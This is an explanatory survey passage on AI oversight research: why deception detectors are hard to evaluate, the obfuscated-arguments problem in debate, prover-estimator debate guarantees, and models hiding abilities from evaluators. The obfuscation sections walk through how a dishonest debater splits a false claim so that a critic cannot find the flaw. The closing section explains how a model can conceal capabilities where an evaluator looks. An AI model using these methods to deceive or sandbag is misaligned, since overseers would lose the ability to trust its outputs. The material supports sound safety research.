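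### Labels for strategic deception

Cundy and Gleave could measure deception because they defined it as contradicting the facts in the conversation, and Kirchner and colleagues could similarly compare solutions with known answers. Labels based on known facts or answers are enough for an overseer who only wants to reject false outputs. But a lie detector would be most useful when nobody can check the output, and then it has to detect something about the policy itself, such as an intention to mislead.

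Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test such a detector. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To calculate a detector's true positive rate, an evaluator needs cases that they are confident are strategic deception.

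The first difficulty is telling strategic deception from habit. A dog that whines at the door to go out and play may be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. An experimenter can test this by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably acting out of habit, so catching it may be little evidence that overseers could catch a model that plans its lies.

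Mixing habitual and strategic lies in a test set can make a detector look much better than it is. If a detector catches 90% of habitual lies and 30% of strategic ones, and nine in ten test cases are habitual, its measured true positive rate is 84%. With the rewards Cundy and Gleave used, a strategic liar would receive 2 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.1 on average, so it would gain by lying even without adapting further to the detector.

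Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a scenario in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and expression, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer models generally classified most of the prompts as unrealistic, though asking the question may have made that answer more likely.

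A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. But when they asked a model playing a character from MASK to stop role-playing, it almost always did. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would label its claim to be Qwen a lie, when it may be closer to an honest mistake.

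Labelling every statement the model knows is false, instead of only strategic lies, would make examples easier to collect, but evaluators would still have to establish what the model believed. Models sometimes state an intention to deceive in their written reasoning. If evaluators rely on these statements for labels, they will count deception the model doesn't mention as honesty, and a detector that works only on stated intentions will seem to catch all deception.

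Researchers can also train a known belief into a model and then train the model to conceal it. They still have to verify that the model holds the belief, which is harder once the model conceals it. Using beliefs that affect the model's actions partly solves this problem, because the actions can reveal a belief that the model's answers conceal. Tasks in which models use software tools may provide clearer evidence for the same reason, although their complexity also allows more innocent explanations for apparent deception.

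Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and a developer would need such a test before taking a disruptive step, such as pausing a deployment, in response to a detector's alarm.

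## False arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Even an overseer who is certain an argument is wrong may be unable to find the flaw. A policy can argue for a false answer in so many plausible steps that an equally capable critic cannot identify the one that fails, and the policy may be unable to identify it either. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, named this the obfuscated arguments problem after it undermined their own rules for debate.

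### Physics debates between people

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. They hoped that an honest debater could show the judge one small false step in an opponent's argument, so that the judge would never have to check the whole argument.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how a team at OpenAI tested this with people in 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One was assigned to defend the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The dishonest debater was no more expert than the honest one. One problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

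Free-form debates were unreliable even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The team therefore switched to recursive debates, where the debaters split a claim into smaller ones each round and chose one to argue about next, until the judge had only a narrow claim to decide.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. They could use "the iceberg's displacement" to mean the ice alone or the ice and its trapped air, depending on which suited the current round. The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds. A teammate could play the copy. The dishonest debater then had to commit to one meaning or risk visibly contradicting themselves.

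But these rules treated an argument as sound if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. To exploit this, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied. This is an observation from practice rather than a measured success rate, and one of the researchers told a reader that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

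Honest arguments could look much like these false ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the problems, and one had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. To favour the honest side on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even that confidence may not be enough, because an argument that needs 60 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, has only a 55% chance of being right as a whole.

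### Why equal ability does not help

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A critic who can examine 20 steps, with no clue where to look, finds the flaw 2% of the time. If the judge accepts whenever the critic finds nothing, the judge wrongly accepts 98% of such arguments. The judge also learns very little when the critic finds nothing, since a judge who thought a flaw was 50% likely should still think it 49.5% likely after 20 steps prove correct.

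Making the critic as capable as the author doesn't solve this, because writing such an argument can take far less work than finding its error. Barnes and Christiano demonstrate this with formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the author picks any statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true and asserts:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

A false claim can be split into two assertions, A and "if A, then the claim", exactly one of which is false. If A is true, the "if" statement is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, the "if" statement counts as true because its condition fails. The argument's author doesn't need to know which case holds. Splitting both assertions again with new statements gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 claims, and the false one is equally likely to be any of them.

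In a recursive debate, the author doesn't have to write all of these claims. The debate follows a single branch, so the author writes only ten statements, one per round. The critic has to guess which branch contains the falsehood and reaches it in about one debate in 1,024. If greater ability lets both sides do twice as much work, the author can go down 20 levels, with about a million possible final claims, while the critic can examine 40 claims instead of 20.

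Random checks work if the argument is short or if its conclusion stays true despite most errors. For example, if the conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is false only when at least 100 steps are false, then 20 random checks will find a false step at least 88% of the time when the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments this short or robust.

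Writing out the full argument and checking every step would also work, but it may be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model's own reasoning can be short even when a version people can judge is too long for the model to produce.

### Suspecting, locating and proving an error

To defeat a false argument under these rules, a critic has to suspect an error, find it and prove it to the judge. Some of these tasks can be far harder than others.

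RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose a policy claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. The critic can run a quick test to show that the number is not prime, so at least one assertion must be false. But finding the false assertion over successive rounds amounts to factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If the critic did find a factor, the judge could easily confirm the error by dividing by it.

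Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to defeat a debate. The critic could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is poor evidence that none exists. Physics experts may have no such explanation. They may distrust an argument because, in their experience, its approach usually gets messy, but a judge without that experience has little reason to believe them.

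The critic's chance of winning is the product of its chances at each stage. If it suspects 99% of false arguments, locates the error in 2% of those, and convinces the judge in 90% of the cases where it locates one, it wins about 1.8% of the time. An evaluator who measured only suspicion would rate this critic almost perfect.

The earlier experiments measured different stages of detecting and proving an error. Elasky and colleagues scored critics on whether they agreed with an answer, which requires only suspicion. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. In the hidden-story debates, where stronger debaters helped, one verified quotation could locate an error and prove it.

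### Probabilities instead of a located flaw

A judge can't reject every argument the critic claims to suspect, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the critic win without locating the flaw, but only if the critic states its suspicion as probabilities that the policy can challenge.

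The policy acts as the prover, which gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The critic acts as the estimator, which says how likely the answer and each subclaim are to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. It breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, the estimator rates those, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly. In each round, the prover's average payoff is

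stake × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover called the old probability too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The new probability is the one implied by the estimator's ratings of the smaller subclaims. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probability, counting as 1 for true and 0 for false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains in these rounds. The prover also gets a small initial reward, which is larger on average when the estimator considers its answer more likely.

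Suppose an argument has four subclaims, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true but gives the conclusion 0%, because it knows that one subclaim is false. If the prover picks a subclaim, calls 75% too low and sends it to the person, it gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the other. Its average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if the prover called 75% too high. The prover therefore can't gain from the obfuscation, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

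### What the theorem guarantees

A dishonest estimator could cast the same doubt on a sound argument. An honest prover, who knows that all four subclaims are true, would gain 0.25 times the stake by challenging an estimate of 75% as too low. But after five rounds of four subclaims there are 1,024 possible final claims, and the estimator can spread its doubt across them so that each appears about 99.9% likely. The honest prover then gains only about 0.001 times the stake.

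For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest prover has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever the estimated answer to each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Any step with q subclaims satisfies this with ρ = q, since the error probabilities can at most add up. The assumption is useful only when ρ is smaller than q. If all four subclaims are true and any three would be enough, the conclusion is wrong only when at least two of the estimates are wrong, so ρ is 2 instead of 4.

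Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Removing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A chain of 300 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 300.

For a debate with d levels of splitting, the theorem gives two guarantees:

- Completeness. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, an honest prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful the estimator is.
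- Soundness. For any prover, there is an estimator with a bounded amount of extra computation that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is an error term that more computation can reduce.

The completeness guarantee allows its conditions to fail on a small share of questions. If we ignore those questions, a prover that is right on 60% of questions can earn at most 60% of the honest prover's guaranteed payoff, plus η, so training should favour honest answers.

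Stability also affects how many debates training requires. In ordinary recursive debate with random choices, five rounds of four subclaims would take around 4⁵ = 1,024 debates to expose the flaw. With a ρ of 2, a useful training signal takes on the order of 2⁵ = 32. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

### Unstable arguments and other limits

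Without stability, soundness still holds, so a prover doesn't benefit on average from making false arguments. But an honest prover is no longer guaranteed a higher reward for a right answer. The overseer avoids rewarding false arguments and also rejects some true ones, because the protocol cannot distinguish the two. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true argument safer than rewarding a false one.

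The protocol rejects mathematical proofs because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts of an argument in a formal language such as Lean, and that the protocol could be used for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The honest physics arguments also depended on many steps, so the protocol might reject them too unless the debaters could find more robust versions.

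The soundness theorem proves that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one, because the construction in the proof requires the right answers. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The estimator can also use any ability the prover has, so the theorem covers a critic about as capable as the policy but gives no guarantee for a much weaker one. The theorem also assumes that people judge the final claims correctly, and nobody has yet shown that language models trained this way behave as it predicts.

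### Concealment where the evaluator looks

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general explanation of why a policy can conceal something without being more capable than its overseer. The paper studies models that hide abilities from an evaluator, and it describes the evaluator by a partition that groups together inputs the evaluator cannot tell apart. A model that can make every distinction the evaluator makes can imitate any agent that makes only those distinctions, and the evaluator cannot tell the model from the agent. Concealment therefore requires "only local sufficiency wherever the evaluator can look", and the model can be much worse than the evaluator elsewhere.

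One of Mahran's examples uses 20 worked solutions as inputs, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge who reads only the final answers sorts them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. A model that reads the reasoning can therefore behave exactly like one that ignores it. A model that mistakes every 8 for a 3 can't hide this weakness, because it has to treat the two answers alike and the judge can see that they differ.

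Adding an observer who reads the reasoning helps only partly. A model that still pretends to ignore the reasoning now fails on the flawed solutions, but so does a model that really can't read it. The evaluators can see the poor performance but can't tell whether it is deliberate.

The same principle applies to the critic that examines 20 of 1,000 steps. It cannot distinguish a sound argument from one whose false step is among the other 980, so it must give both the same verdict. But Mahran proves only that a successful imitation exists, not that a model can find it, and he assumes that the evaluator's perception is exact, whereas real judges are inconsistent. A policy also has to know what the evaluator can distinguish. If the critic chooses its 20 steps at random, the policy cannot know which ones it will examine, so it has to use few false steps to avoid detection.
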